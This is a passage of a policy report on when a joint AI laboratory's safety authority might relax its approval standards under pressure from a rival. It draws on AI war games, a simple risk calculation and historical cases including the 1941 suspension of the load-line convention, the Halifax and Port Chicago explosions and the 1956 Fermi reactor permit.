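War games put people in roles closer to those in a joint laboratory. The best documented is "Intelligence Rising", a tabletop exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed from 2018. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among the branches of a technology tree. A facilitator then works out the results.

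*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, the companies usually raced each other, and they stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. International agreements appeared repeatedly but were often fragile. For a joint laboratory, the companies' conduct is more worrying than the fragility of the agreements, because a safety authority that relies on management's account of the laboratory's testing could be given the same reassurances.

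These findings come from what three senior facilitators recalled in structured interviews, so they don't measure how often any outcome occurs. The facilitators also heavily influence what happens. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials. About an hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Another moderator might have judged the effect differently. The game's designers also built it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk, so it would be surprising if races in it usually ended well.

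RAND, the American research institute, has run exercises about government decisions in an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the US government's normal procedures. This resembles the fourth form of relaxation, a route around the authority, and belief in a first-mover advantage was enough to make people propose it.

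Role-players can raise options and arguments that a model leaves out. But they know that the game will end that afternoon, and they do not have to defend a decision to voters or face an inquiry after an accident. This could make them more reckless than real officials, or willing to sign agreements that a real government would refuse.

### When approval is the safer choice

The case for faster approval is strongest when it reduces the total risk of an accident. Suppose the joint laboratory's new model has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident if the safety authority approves it now, but a 4 percent chance after three more months of testing. During those months the rival might deploy first, and its system has a 15 percent chance of causing a serious accident.

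If *p* is the probability that the rival deploys first, the risk from waiting is

4 × (1 − *p*) + 15 × *p* = 4 + 11*p* percent.

If *p* is 30 percent, waiting carries a risk of 7.3 percent, and the authority should refuse. If *p* is 70 percent, the risk of waiting rises to 11.7 percent, and approving now is safer. The two choices are equally risky when *p* is 6/11, or about 55 percent.

Above that point, a refusal exposes the public to more danger than an approval. Holding the joint laboratory to its testing schedule would not help people harmed by the rival's system, even if it let the authority feel blameless. An authority that exists to protect the public has a reason to count accidents wherever they start. Refusing could also use up political support that the authority would need later, when it had a better reason to refuse. Some AI companies already accept a version of this argument,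 in policy clauses that let them relax a safeguard if a competitor goes ahead without it.

The argument depends heavily on the rival being more careless than the laboratory would be if it hurried. The next table keeps the laboratory's two figures and changes only the rival's.

| Accident risk if the rival deploys first | Approving now is safer if the rival's chance of being first is above |
|---|---|
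| 10% or less | Never |
| 12% | 75% |
| 15% | 55% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 23% |

The result depends heavily on two more assumptions. The first is that an accident is equally bad whoever causes it, and that a safe deployment by the rival does no harm. The members may disagree that a safe deployment by the rival is harmless. If they consider it one tenth as bad as an accident, their break-even falls from 55 to 31 percent. At a probability of 40 percent, they would want approval while an authority that counted only accidents would refuse, even though both accepted the same figures. The members' view need not be selfish, since a hostile government with the most powerful AI could harm their citizens without any accident.

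The calculation also assumes that only the first deployment counts. If the rival would deploy its system anyway, approving early does not remove the rival's 15 percent accident risk. If the order of deployment did not affect either system's risk, the chance of at least one accident would be 23.5 percent with early approval and 18.4 percent with waiting. Waiting would then be safer however fast the rival was. Members who want early approval therefore need to explain how deploying first would stop the rival or make its system safer.

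Finally, the rival may respond to an early approval by cutting its own testing. Its accident risk might then be 20 percent when the laboratory's next model comes up for review, which would lower the break-even from 55 percent to 38 percent and make the next early approval easier to justify.

Even if everyone accepts the assumptions, the decision depends on *p*, which the members' intelligence services will usually supply. If they report 70 percent when the true figure is 30, the authority approves and adds 2.7 points of risk. If they report 30 percent when the true figure is 70, it waits and adds 1.7 points. The worst mistake is to approve because of a rival that has no chance of deploying first, which adds 6 points.

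### The German bomb and the missile gap

In the two best-known precedents for that mistake, a rival was one reason for hurrying, and the people in a hurry had misjudged that rival. Neither case involved a safety authority with the power to refuse, so they provide little evidence about how well a veto holds up.

American scientists began work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany never came close. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues think uncertainty about German progress was part of why the United States favoured development over safety. They cite evidence that once success seemed near, American scientists went ahead without checking necessary calculations. In this report's terms, that would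 count as proceeding on thinner evidence of safety.

The physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The project's scientists showed that this was very unlikely, but Teller and others remained worried until after the first test in July 1945. Germany, the original rival, had surrendered about ten weeks earlier. By then the war against Japan had given the project another purpose, so Germany's defeat did not lead to more time for caution.

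The scientists' fear was understandable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission and wartime secrecy hid how little had come of it. An honest adviser in 1942 might well have put *p* above the break-even value. A safety authority would have needed either its own source of information or a promise to review the decision when better information arrived.

The missile gap estimate came from the US Air Force, which had a stake in the answer. By 1957 it privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and could have hundreds as early as 1959. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with their own 40.

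A high estimate of Soviet missile strength helped the Air Force argue for a larger missile force and helped Khrushchev look stronger than he was. A joint laboratory could face the same combination of interests if a rival program exaggerated its progress to attract investors or intimidate competitors while the laboratory's members were looking for a reason to hurry. The American build-up continued after the estimate was corrected, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles.

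Governments can also underestimate a rival's progress, as the United States did before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given the speed of the American satellite program a low priority. An authority that dismissed every warning about a rival as exaggerated would also sometimes be wrong.

AI will probably be harder to judge than missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted the way planes or missiles can, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. They also argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, despite American talk of a race. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list how to measure an American lead as an open research question.

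Governments may struggle to judge even the AI programs in their own countries. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes crisis exercises in which governments had to rely on whatever the AI developer chose to share. A safety authority that receives a figure for *p* from its members should therefore ask how they arrived at it and what evidence would change it. A treaty could also require an independent assessment before anyone used the rival as a reason for approval.

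## Wartime case reports: ship loading and explosives

The danger to merchant shipping during the two world wars was real, unlike the German bomb and the missile gap, which Americans had overestimated. Governments wanted to get as much cargo as possible past the submarines. In 1941 the United States publicly suspended a treaty that limited how low a loaded ship could sit in the water. At Halifax in 1917 and Port Chicago in 1944, naval authorities relaxed precautions for handling explosives through everyday practice, and explosions at the two ports killed more than 2,000 people.

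### Why ships have load lines

A load line is a mark on a ship's side that shows how deep the ship may sit when loaded. The height from the mark to the deck is the freeboard. The watertight part of the hull above the waterline gives the ship reserve buoyancy, which keeps it afloat when waves break over it or water gets in. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Plimsoll Line* describes how Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant and Member of Parliament, campaigned for years against overloaded "coffin ships" until an act of 1876 made the marks compulsory. The British still call the mark the Plimsoll line.

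Loading ships deeper is commercially tempting because it adds capacity without new construction. Suppose a cargo ship is 430 feet long and 57 feet wide, and its outline at the waterline fills 80 percent of that rectangle. If it sits 12 inches deeper, it displaces about 19,600 more cubic feet of seawater. A ton of seawater takes up about 35 cubic feet, so the ship can carry about 560 more tons. If its old limit was 10,000 tons, that is a gain of 5.6 percent.

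The same 12 inches come off the freeboard. According to *International Convention on Load Lines*, by the UN shipping agency, the IMO, the 1930 rules were based mainly on reserve buoyancy, but people already recognised that freeboard should also keep a ship stable and protect its hull from the strain of overloading.

In wartime there is also a safety argument for loading ships deeper. A fleet that carries 5.6 percent more on each voyage can deliver the same cargo with about 5 percent fewer sailings, and so expose fewer crews to submarines. But this works only for heavy cargoes such as oil or ore, because a light, bulky cargo fills the hold before the ship reaches its load line. A more deeply loaded ship is also slower, and if each round voyage took 5 percent longer, nearly all of the gain would disappear.

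### What the 1930 convention allowed

Britain had planned an international agreement on load lines before the First World War. In December 1929, the British ambassador, Howard, told the US Secretary of State that a conference on the seaworthiness of cargo ships was supposed to complete the work of the 1913 conference on passenger ships, but the war intervened (*The British Ambassador (Howard) to the Secretary of State*). Governments signed the *International Convention Respecting Load Lines, 1930* in London in July 1930.

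It covered most merchant ships of 150 tons or more on international voyages. Each government surveyed and marked its own ships, with different limits for different seas and seasons, and issued certificates that the others had to accept. Officers in a foreign port could check that a visiting ship was not loaded beyond its certificate. American officers could therefore inspect a British ship taking on cargo in New York, so Britain could not decide on its own to let its ships leave New York lower in the water.

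Under Article 20, any government could propose a change at any time, but the change took effect only if every party accepted it. Germany, Italy and Japan had all signed the convention, so by 1941 there was no hope of unanimous acceptance. A government could also leave the convention after being bound by it for five years, but Article 25 required twelve months' notice. If the United States had given notice on 9 August 1941, it would have remained bound until August 1942.

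A protocol had once provided a quicker procedure for tankers. The United States could call a conference on tanker freeboard, whose conclusions would take effect unless a government objected within six months. But it could call the conference only during the convention's first five years, which ended before the war began. The convention had no exemption clause for war. Its article on *force majeure* covered storms and similar emergencies that drove ships off course or delayed them.

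### Deeper loading in Britain and on the American coast

Britain found a way to load some ships more deeply without abandoning the rules. An open shelter-deck ship had top-deck openings that the crew could not permanently close, so surveyors measured the freeboard from the deck below. If the owner closed the openings, surveyors could measure from the top deck, and the ship could legally carry more. Britain had used this method in the First World War. According to Hansard (1917), the official record of Parliament, a minister told the Commons that there was "no question of abolishing the load line" and that the government had been advised that the change did not increase the danger.

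The government was cautious when the question came up again. In October 1939 the shipping minister said that suggestions for relaxing the rules would need very close examination, according to Hansard's *Plimsoll Line*. In March 1941 another member asked whether the load line was still operating, and the minister replied, "Most certainly" (Hansard, 1941). He also admitted that inspectors did not check the seaworthiness of every ship before it left port, so a captain might have exceeded even the official limit without anyone noticing.

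By April 1941 the government had decided to close shelter decks and reassign load lines. In Hansard (1941), the Labour member R. J. Taylor objected that the extra weight would strain the ships, slow them down and expose their crews to more damage in bad weather. Major Dugdale replied that the government would allow the change only where a ship's structure could bear it. No ship would gain more than twelve inches of draught, and ships would use the extra depth "with discretion in exceptional trades and under exceptional conditions". The change reduced the margin of safety, but somebody had to examine each ship, and the extra draught was limited.

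The United States began with ships that the treaty did not cover. Congress's *Load line. Amending coastwise load line act, 1935, as amended* (1941) shows that a congressional committee took evidence on a coastal shipping bill in a closed session on 11 June. The resulting act, Congress's *Load line* (1941), became law 22 days later, on 3 July, and allowed the Secretary of Commerce to change the marks on coastal ships so they could carry more. Harold Ickes, who coordinated the country's oil supplies, then urged the companies shipping oil from the Gulf of Mexico to the East Coast to use the new limits immediately.

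### From a conversation in June to a proclamation in August

International voyages required diplomacy. The US State Department's *Suspension of the Load Line Convention for the duration of the emergency* begins with a conversation that the Acting Secretary of State recorded on 26 June. He wrote to John Winant, the ambassador in London, on 10 July. Winant replied on 18 July and, after another telegram on 21 July, again on 26 July.

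Two days after that second reply, Francis Biddle, the Acting Attorney General, gave President Roosevelt his legal opinion. Biddle relied on *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine that a treaty may cease to bind when the circumstances behind it have fundamentally changed. He advised that a state harmed by such a change had an "unquestioned right" to suspend the convention. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties later confined the doctrine to narrow conditions.

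The State Department telegraphed its ambassador in Cuba on 1 August and Winant on 7 August. On 9 August Roosevelt issued his proclamation, *International Load Lines Convention* (1941), which appeared in the Federal Register three days later. The proclamation suspended the convention in American ports and waters, and for the United States generally, "for the duration of the present emergency". The State Department announced that it had consulted the eight American republics that were parties to the convention (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay) and that all had agreed.

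Two days before the proclamation, a member of Parliament in London asked about public anxiety over "the raising of the Plimsoll line". In its written answer (Hansard, 1941), the government promised "a very full regard to the safety of the ships" but did not say how deeply they would be loaded or who would check.

### Briggs's critique

Herbert Briggs, an American international lawyer, attacked Biddle's reasoning in *The Attorney General Invokes Rebus Sic Stantibus* (1942). He objected mainly that a state could not apply the doctrine by itself. Biddle had quoted the British jurist Sir John Fischer Williams in support, but left out the end of the passage, where Williams concluded that no state could change its obligations by a unilateral declaration. Williams also wrote there that a claim of changed conditions needed either the assent of all interested parties or a tribunal's decision, neither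 of which the United States had.

The agreement of the eight republics did not satisfy Article 20, which required acceptance by every party, because the eight were only some of the parties. Briggs also pointed out that neither Biddle nor Roosevelt had claimed to be following Article 20. The State Department's announcement made the suspension look more cooperative, but it did not show that anyone had used the treaty's own procedure.

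Briggs checked the other citations too. Biddle had cited the sixth edition of Oppenheim's *International Law*, which was not yet in print. Neither the fifth edition nor the passage he cited from Lord McNair's book on treaties supported him. Briggs could not work out which sixteen maritime states Biddle meant when he described how far the war had disrupted the convention. Briggs also drew on a 1934 study by Chesney Hill, who found that lawyers usually treated the doctrine as a ground for ending a treaty's obligations, rather than suspending or revising them. In Hill's view, a change of circumstances mattered only in relation to what the parties had intended when they signed. Biddle therefore could not rely on the war alone and had to show that the governments of 1930 meant their limits for peacetime.

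It was also unclear whether the suspension was meant to help Britain or to relieve an oil shortage at home. Ickes had asked for it on 17 July, but the tankers on the American coast were not on international voyages, and the July act had already loosened their limits. In October his office announced that the British were returning forty tankers to normal American service. According to the diplomatic record, the State Department had written to London a week before Ickes made his request, which suggests that the shortage at home was not the whole explanation.

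Biddle's legal argument was weak, but he had a practical case. Some parties were at war with one another, and a year's notice would have meant a year of lighter cargoes while Britain was losing ships. Briggs objected to the claim that setting the treaty aside was an unquestioned right. If the government had openly admitted that it was breaking the treaty for a good reason, the rule would have been clearer in the next emergency.

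Briggs's critique would not protect a joint laboratory's safety rule if every member wanted faster approvals. He found that the United States lacked the consent of all the parties, because its enemies were among them. The laboratory's members could all consent and so amend the rule lawfully and quickly.

### What the suspension gained and cost

On 21 December 1945 Truman (1945) declared that Roosevelt's suspension was "no longer necessary or desirable" and revoked it from 1 January 1946, almost four months after Japan's formal surrender. It had lasted nearly four years and five months, much longer than the tanker shortage that Ickes had complained about. But because Roosevelt had suspended the limits instead of amending them, Truman could restore them on his own. If all the parties had agreed to a looser limit in 1941, any one of them could have blocked the return to the old one, as the member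 with the highest ideal limit could in the five-member example.

It is much harder to say how much extra cargo ships carried because of the change. When the convention's load lines came into use, the British government said in Hansard (1932) that a reliable estimate of the extra capacity would take "an altogether undue amount of labour". *Merchant Shipping and the Demands of War* (Behrens, 1955), part of Britain's official war history, lists the main factors that determined how much dry cargo the fleet could carry, including the number of ships under repair, the choice of routes, time in port, convoy speed and the packing of cargo. Deeper loading is not on the list. That suggests it mattered less than avoiding delays, at least for dry cargo, but Behrens leaves out tankers and coastal ships, which probably gained the most.

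It is also unclear how many people died as a result. There does not seem to be an official count of ships lost because they were too deep in the water. Such a count would have been difficult to make, because a ship with less reserve buoyancy may sink after a torpedo strike it would otherwise have survived, and the records would attribute the loss to the torpedo. The peacetime estimate of risk was therefore the best guide available, and the officials who set it aside had little chance of learning whether they had been right.

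### Halifax, 1917

Before the First World War, port rules kept ships with dangerous cargoes out of the inner harbour at Halifax, in Canada. Once German submarines threatened the coast, the naval authorities let munitions ships in to wait for a convoy behind the anti-submarine nets in Bedford Basin, at the head of the harbour. This protected the ships and their crews, but it brought explosives through a narrow channel beside a city.

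The French ship *Mont-Blanc* had loaded more than 2,500 tons of explosives in New York and carried drums of benzol, a flammable fuel, on its deck. It was too slow for a convoy from New York, so it went to Halifax to join one there. It arrived on the evening of 5 December 1917, after the nets had closed, and entered the next morning. In the Narrows it collided with the *Imo*, a Norwegian ship leaving to collect relief supplies for Belgium. The benzol caught fire, the crew fled, and about twenty minutes later the ship exploded. About 1,800 people died and 9,000 were injured.

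Even while admitting munitions ships, the navy could have kept the channel clear of other traffic as the *Mont-Blanc* passed, but its regulations did not require this. Commander Evan Wyatt, the officer responsible for movements in the harbour, did not know that the *Imo* was leaving. Pilots were supposed to report departures to his office but had stopped doing so. Wyatt told the inquiry that he had complained to his superior about this.

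Justice Arthur Drysdale led the official inquiry, which reported in February 1918. He blamed the collision on the *Mont-Blanc*'s captain and pilot, and criticised Wyatt for failing to keep track of the harbour's traffic. Prosecutors charged all three men, but none was convicted. The Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal, decided in 1920 that both ships were equally at fault.

Drysdale's report also found that the wartime regulations did not deal satisfactorily with ships carrying explosives and urged the authorities to write better ones. He accepted that explosives had to keep moving while the war lasted. That seems the most useful finding for a safety authority, because it separates the decision to take a risk from the precautions that should have accompanied it. The naval authorities had a strong reason to bring munitions ships inside the nets, but a much weaker one to let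 other ships use the Narrows at the same time, since that saved perhaps an hour.

### Port Chicago, 1944

Port Chicago, a naval depot near San Francisco, loaded ammunition for the war in the Pacific. The US Coast Guard was something closer to a safety authority there. It supervised the loading of explosives in American ports, and in October 1943 it issued regulations for handling military explosives on ships. But during the war the Coast Guard was under the Navy, which also ran the depot.

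Commanders at Port Chicago pressed openly for speed. Captain Nelson Goss, whose command included the depot, set a target of ten tons per hatch per hour, which most of the loading officers thought too high. Captain Merrill Kinne, who ran the depot, posted each division's tonnage on a chalkboard, and junior officers bet on the results. Most of the loaders were Black sailors whom the Navy had given little training with explosives, and their white officers had received little more.

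Officers often departed from the Coast Guard's regulations because they considered some of the prescribed methods too slow and, in the conditions at the pier, less safe than their own. This may have been an honest technical disagreement, but the people settling it were also responsible for meeting the target. Commander Paul Cronk, who led a Coast Guard detail at the dock, warned the Navy that conditions were ripe for disaster. He withdrew his men when the Navy would not change its methods.

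The loading at Port Chicago continued without inspectors after Cronk's decision, which would have stopped the work in a system with a binding veto. On 17 July 1944 about 5,000 tons of ammunition exploded on the pier and aboard the *E. A. Bryan*, killing 320 people and injuring 390.

The Navy's court of inquiry heard 125 witnesses but could not determine the cause. It considered sabotage, defective ammunition, faulty equipment and rough handling by the loaders. It cleared the officers and did not find that the tonnage contests had caused the explosion, although the judge advocate, the court's legal officer, warned that loading explosives should never be a matter of competition. It is uncertain, then, whether following the Coast Guard's rules would have prevented the disaster, and the case is better evidence of how the Navy treated an objection than of what set off the ammunition.

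Three weeks later, 258 sailors refused to go back to loading ammunition. The Navy convicted fifty of them of mutiny and punished the others for disobeying orders. It exonerated them in 2024, eighty years after the explosion.

### Open suspension and everyday practice

The table puts the five questions to each case.

| Question | Load lines, 1941 | Halifax, 1917 | Port Chicago, 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
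| Were the principals unanimous? | Eight American republics agreed; the treaty needed every party | Apparently; both the British and the Canadians wanted convoys to sail | Yes; the Navy controlled both the depot and the Coast Guard |
| Was a rival the reason? | Partly; oil supply at home was another | Yes, German submarines | Yes, through the demand for ammunition in the Pacific |
| What was relaxed? | The standard | The standard for admitting ships, and in practice the reporting of departures | The standard, and a route opened around the Coast Guard |
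| What did the law require? | Consent of all parties, or a year's notice | Little; the navy wrote the wartime harbour rules | Coast Guard regulations, with no effective veto at a naval depot |
| Who broke ranks? | No government consulted; Briggs objected afterwards | Wyatt, about the pilots only | Cronk, and later the sailors |

Roosevelt issued his suspension openly, with a date and a defined scope, so Briggs could criticise it within a year and Truman could revoke it. But it would last until a president declared the "emergency" over, and nobody had to review the limits in the meantime. A joint laboratory could be equally open about relaxing a safety rule but set a time limit, for instance by making the relaxation lapse after ninety days unless the members renewed it.

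Pilots at Halifax left departures unreported though nobody had signed a document excusing them, and Port Chicago put a target of ten tons an hour above the Coast Guard's rules without announcing it. Neither change had an expiry date because neither had been made officially. Wyatt and Cronk both noticed, but outsiders had no public decision to challenge, and wartime secrecy would have kept most of them away anyway.

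Openness made the load line decision easier to reverse, which is valuable when nobody can measure the harm. But these cases cannot show that openness made the decision wiser, or that open relaxations are safe. Deeper loading puts one ship at a time at slightly greater risk, while a single cargo of explosives can destroy a district. If Roosevelt had publicly suspended the rules for explosives, the explosion could have been just as large.

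### The cases that never had an inquiry

The records of Halifax and Port Chicago are detailed because so many people died there. The *Mont-Blanc* was loaded in New York without an accident, so no court asked whether the loaders had cut corners. Port Chicago began loading ships in December 1942, but the records from the nineteen months before the explosion contain little about its methods beyond tonnage figures.

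Suppose that 200 ports relax a safety rule during a war and three of them suffer a disaster. A historian who works from official inquiries will find only those three ports, and may conclude that relaxing the rule is nearly always fatal, when the actual rate was 1.5 percent. Estimating the effect of the relaxation also requires a comparison with ports that kept the rule. If another 200 ports kept it and two of them had disasters, relaxing it raised the risk by only half a percentage point.

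Inquiries are also poorly suited to this purpose because investigators start with an explosion and search for departures from the rules, which they will usually find in any busy port. Pilots in other ports may have neglected their reports as often as those at Halifax did. Investigators may also have their own interests, as the Navy did at Port Chicago.

The error can also run in the other direction. Some of the ships that submarines sank may have been lost because the load lines were suspended, so the lack of an inquiry doesn't show that the suspension was harmless. A fairer test would start with every request for faster approval, including those an authority refused, and follow what happened after each one. Wartime ports did not keep such records, but some peacetime regulators do.

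## Cold War case reports: reactors and submarines

In August 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission let a group of power companies start building an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers had written that they could not yet say it would be safe there. Part of the core melted ten years later. The permit led to a fight in Congress, a public hearing and a Supreme Court case, which brought out letters and minutes written before anyone knew how the reactor would perform. Historians therefore do not have to rely on an accident inquiry. Mazuzan and Walker used those records in *Controlling the Atom* (1984). They were historians at the agency that inherited the Commission's safety work, and they say the agency placed no restrictions on their conclusions.

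### The reactor at Lagoona Beach

The Commission built nuclear weapons, encouraged private companies to develop nuclear power, and was supposed to protect the public from both. For safety advice it relied on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time panel of outside experts with no veto. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of members from both houses of Congress, oversaw the Commission.

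Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, had organised the companies into the Power Reactor Development Company. They chose a site at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo, and named the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

Most reactors of the time used a material such as water to slow down the neutrons that split uranium atoms. The Fermi plant would be a fast breeder, which leaves the neutrons fast. It would use spare neutrons to turn a common form of uranium into plutonium, making at least as much fuel as it consumed. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which carries heat away very well but can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

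The companies wanted to generate 100 megawatts of electricity, but the Commission's experimental breeder in Idaho, EBR-I, produced 1.7 megawatts. A 15-megawatt successor, EBR-II, was not due to run until 1959, too late to serve as a prototype.

In a safe reactor the chain reaction weakens as the core heats up, but tests on EBR-I had shown that under some conditions its chain reaction grew stronger. On 29 November 1955 scientists investigated this by raising the power while cutting the flow of coolant. They knew the fuel might melt and had planned a quick shutdown. The operator misunderstood the signal and began lowering the control rods by motor, the slower method. The whole incident took two seconds, and by the time the chief scientist hit the fast control, part of the core had melted.

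### The letter of 6 June 1956

The companies applied for a construction permit in January 1956. The safeguards committee met on 3 June, and three days later its chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent the committee's advice to the Commission. The committee knew of no facts showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach. But there was not enough information to give assurance that it could run there "without public hazard", and the committee doubted that enough would exist by the time the companies wanted to start it up.

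In its letter, the committee said it still needed proof that the instability in EBR-I could not occur in the new design, and experiments on whether melted fuel could collect into a new critical mass and break the containment building. It also wanted the Commission to put more effort into EBR-II. It did not advise the Commission to refuse a construction permit. The companies would need a separate licence to operate the finished reactor, and the committee left open whether the answers could wait until then.

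Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, explained the letter to the Commission's staff. He put his confidence in the proposed experiments at about 95 percent, but some of his colleagues' confidence was as low as 50 percent.

Brooks also said that the committee should take the most cautious position on the hazard, and that the Commission, knowing the risks, should then decide "what probability of an accident they are willing to accept", considering how important the program was to the country.

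This clearly helps when a rival is gaining. The committee is not responsible for considering the country's position, so nobody can ask it to skew its estimate because the country is behind. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a separate geopolitics division is based on the same idea.

But a deliberately cautious estimate is hard to use, because if the Commission knows its advisers lean toward caution, it has to guess how far to correct for this and will be tempted to correct too much. Harold Price, who ran the licensing staff, told the commissioners that everyone agreed on what the safety problems were and differed only in their optimism about solving them. Brooks's percentages were more useful here than the letter because they showed how much their optimism differed.

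The arrangement also depends on who makes the trade-off. The Commission had to judge a reactor it was also promoting, which it had accepted into a program to demonstrate private nuclear power. As long as the letter stayed secret, the commissioners could take the risk without disclosing that they had been warned.

### How the warning got out

Clarence Cannon, the Democrat who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, wanted reactors built faster. At a hearing on 28 June, he told Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, that the United States was falling behind other countries and that Strauss had not brought "a program to maintain a lead, if you had a lead". Cannon cited the Detroit project as an example of endless negotiation with nothing built.

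Strauss replied that the companies had already spent $8 million of their own money and would break ground on 8 August, and that he intended to be at the ceremony. He was trying to show that private industry moved quickly, but his agency had not yet approved the reactor.

Commissioner Thomas Murray testified the next day. Cannon's subcommittee had cut a request for research money from $55 million to $15 million, and Murray wanted the cut reversed. To show why breeder research needed the money, he read out the conclusions of the safeguards committee's letter, making its warning public for the first time.

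The same day, Murray told Senator Clinton Anderson about the letter. Anderson, the Democrat who chaired the Joint Committee, later wrote that Murray thought the Commission meant to ignore the signs of danger and grant the permit. Personal dislike also played a part, because Murray and Strauss clashed often and Anderson had a long-standing feud with Strauss.

Anderson demanded the letter on 9 July. The commissioners feared that releasing it would set a precedent. Price argued that people would misread a document taken out of the ordinary exchanges between his staff and the committee, and others worried that advisers would stop writing candidly. On 13 July the Commission sent Anderson a copy, but asked him to treat it as "administratively confidential". His staff sent it back the same day. The Commission refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan, G. Mennen Williams.

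The argument about confidential advice was reasonable in principle, but Price had already given the letter to the companies in mid-June, so the applicant could read the warning while the governor of the state where it wanted to build could not. When the commissioners learned this in October, they released the letter and admitted that asking for secrecy had been a mistake.

### A conditional permit

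On 11 July the companies amended their application and promised many of the tests the committee had asked for. Price's staff then recommended a permit, on condition that the companies resolve the safety problems before the reactor ran.

The commissioners voted on 1 August. McCullough told them that the committee's view had not changed, and Murray said he was therefore opposed. Harold Vance conceded that the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he thought the problems would probably be solved and that waiting might delay "a very important program". Strauss and Willard Libby agreed with him. The fifth commissioner, John von Neumann, was too ill to take part in much of the Commission's work that year. Murray asked for the press release to mention the split vote, but the other three refused.

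The Commission relaxed its review by letting construction begin with less evidence, on a promise that the rest would follow. It did not lower the standard for operating the reactor.

It is less clear that the Commission had overridden its advisers. McCullough wrote to his colleagues a week later that he did not think the Commission had gone against their advice, since it had tied its own research to the project. He called the result "temporarily a happy solution". Murray and Anderson thought the Commission had ignored a warning, so a historian could classify the decision as an override or not.

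### Agreed on speed, divided on ownership

Almost everyone with power over the reactor wanted nuclear electricity quickly, but they disagreed about who should own the plants. Strauss and the Eisenhower administration wanted private companies to build them. Most Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted the government to build some of its own. They supported a bill by Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield directing the Commission to build six prototypes. Holifield said leading the world would take "a crash effort of the Government". The Senate passed the bill on 12 July, but on 24 July the House sent it back to committee by 203 votes to 191.

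The permit followed on 4 August, in an election year. That afternoon Anderson, Holifield and the Joint Committee's staff director met an official of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, in Holifield's office to discuss how to fight the permit. A lawsuit by the Joint Committee had already been ruled out, so Holifield asked whether a union could picket the groundbreaking. The official said that would break labour law. Anderson then suggested to Walter Reuther, head of the car workers' union, that his union intervene. On 31 August three unions asked the Commission to suspend the permit and hold a hearing.

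An adviser had urged Reuther to act, arguing that the permit proved Strauss would relax safety rules to show that private enterprise could build reactors. In public, Reuther said that nothing would be more tragic than turning a safety question into a dispute over public and private power.

Apart from Murray, the Fermi case had no cautious hold-out like the one in the five-member example. But the two sides were quarrelling about something else, and one could use the other's safety problem against it. If the reactor had been one of the six government prototypes, Strauss's opponents would have had much less reason to publicise the letter, although Strauss might have done so instead.

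Their concern may still have been sincere. Holifield wanted power reactors at isolated sites regardless of who owned them, and he later voted alone against his own committee's insurance bill. But the technical letter became a national story because of the dispute over ownership.

The people living nearest the reactor helped less than one might expect. Governor Williams was angry at first, and Anderson and the unions pressed him to go to court. But a committee he had appointed to encourage atomic development in Michigan told him that the permit's conditions were adequate, and he accepted them. A member state that hosts a joint laboratory's data centres may likewise want them more than it fears an accident.

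### The 1957 law

The controversy changed the rules more than it changed the reactor. Anderson ordered a study of how the Commission licensed reactors, and in March 1957 he introduced a bill based on it. The bill would establish the safeguards committee by statute, require it to review every power reactor, make its reports public, and require a public hearing on every application.

The Commission disliked all of this. Its officials expected delays, heavier work for part-time advisers, and blander reports. It had already begun publishing its own staff's analyses, hoping Congress would not change the law.

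But the Commission badly wanted another law, the Price-Anderson Act, which would have the government cover up to $500 million in damage from a reactor accident beyond what private insurers would pay. A General Electric manager told the Joint Committee that without the act, his company would stop work on a large reactor in Illinois. Anderson attached his reforms to the insurance bill. Strauss and his colleagues then supported the whole package, and Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1957.

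For the insurance debate, the Commission had asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to estimate the damage from a severe accident. The study assumed a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about thirty miles from a major city, which would describe the Fermi plant fairly well. The worst case was up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and about $7 billion in property damage. The experts who were willing to guess put the yearly chance of a major release from one reactor between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, a 10,000-fold range, and the study warned that these numbers had no demonstrable basis in fact. A safety authority in 1957 could not have enforced a numerical risk limit like the one in the five-member example, because nobody could have determined whether a reactor met it.

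Holifield proposed going further, with an amendment that would have barred the Commission from licensing a reactor if the safeguards committee reported against it. He said this "would give the Reactor Committee some teeth". The House rejected the amendment overwhelmingly. Congress was willing to make it embarrassing for the Commission to ignore the committee's objections, but not to let outside experts block a reactor.

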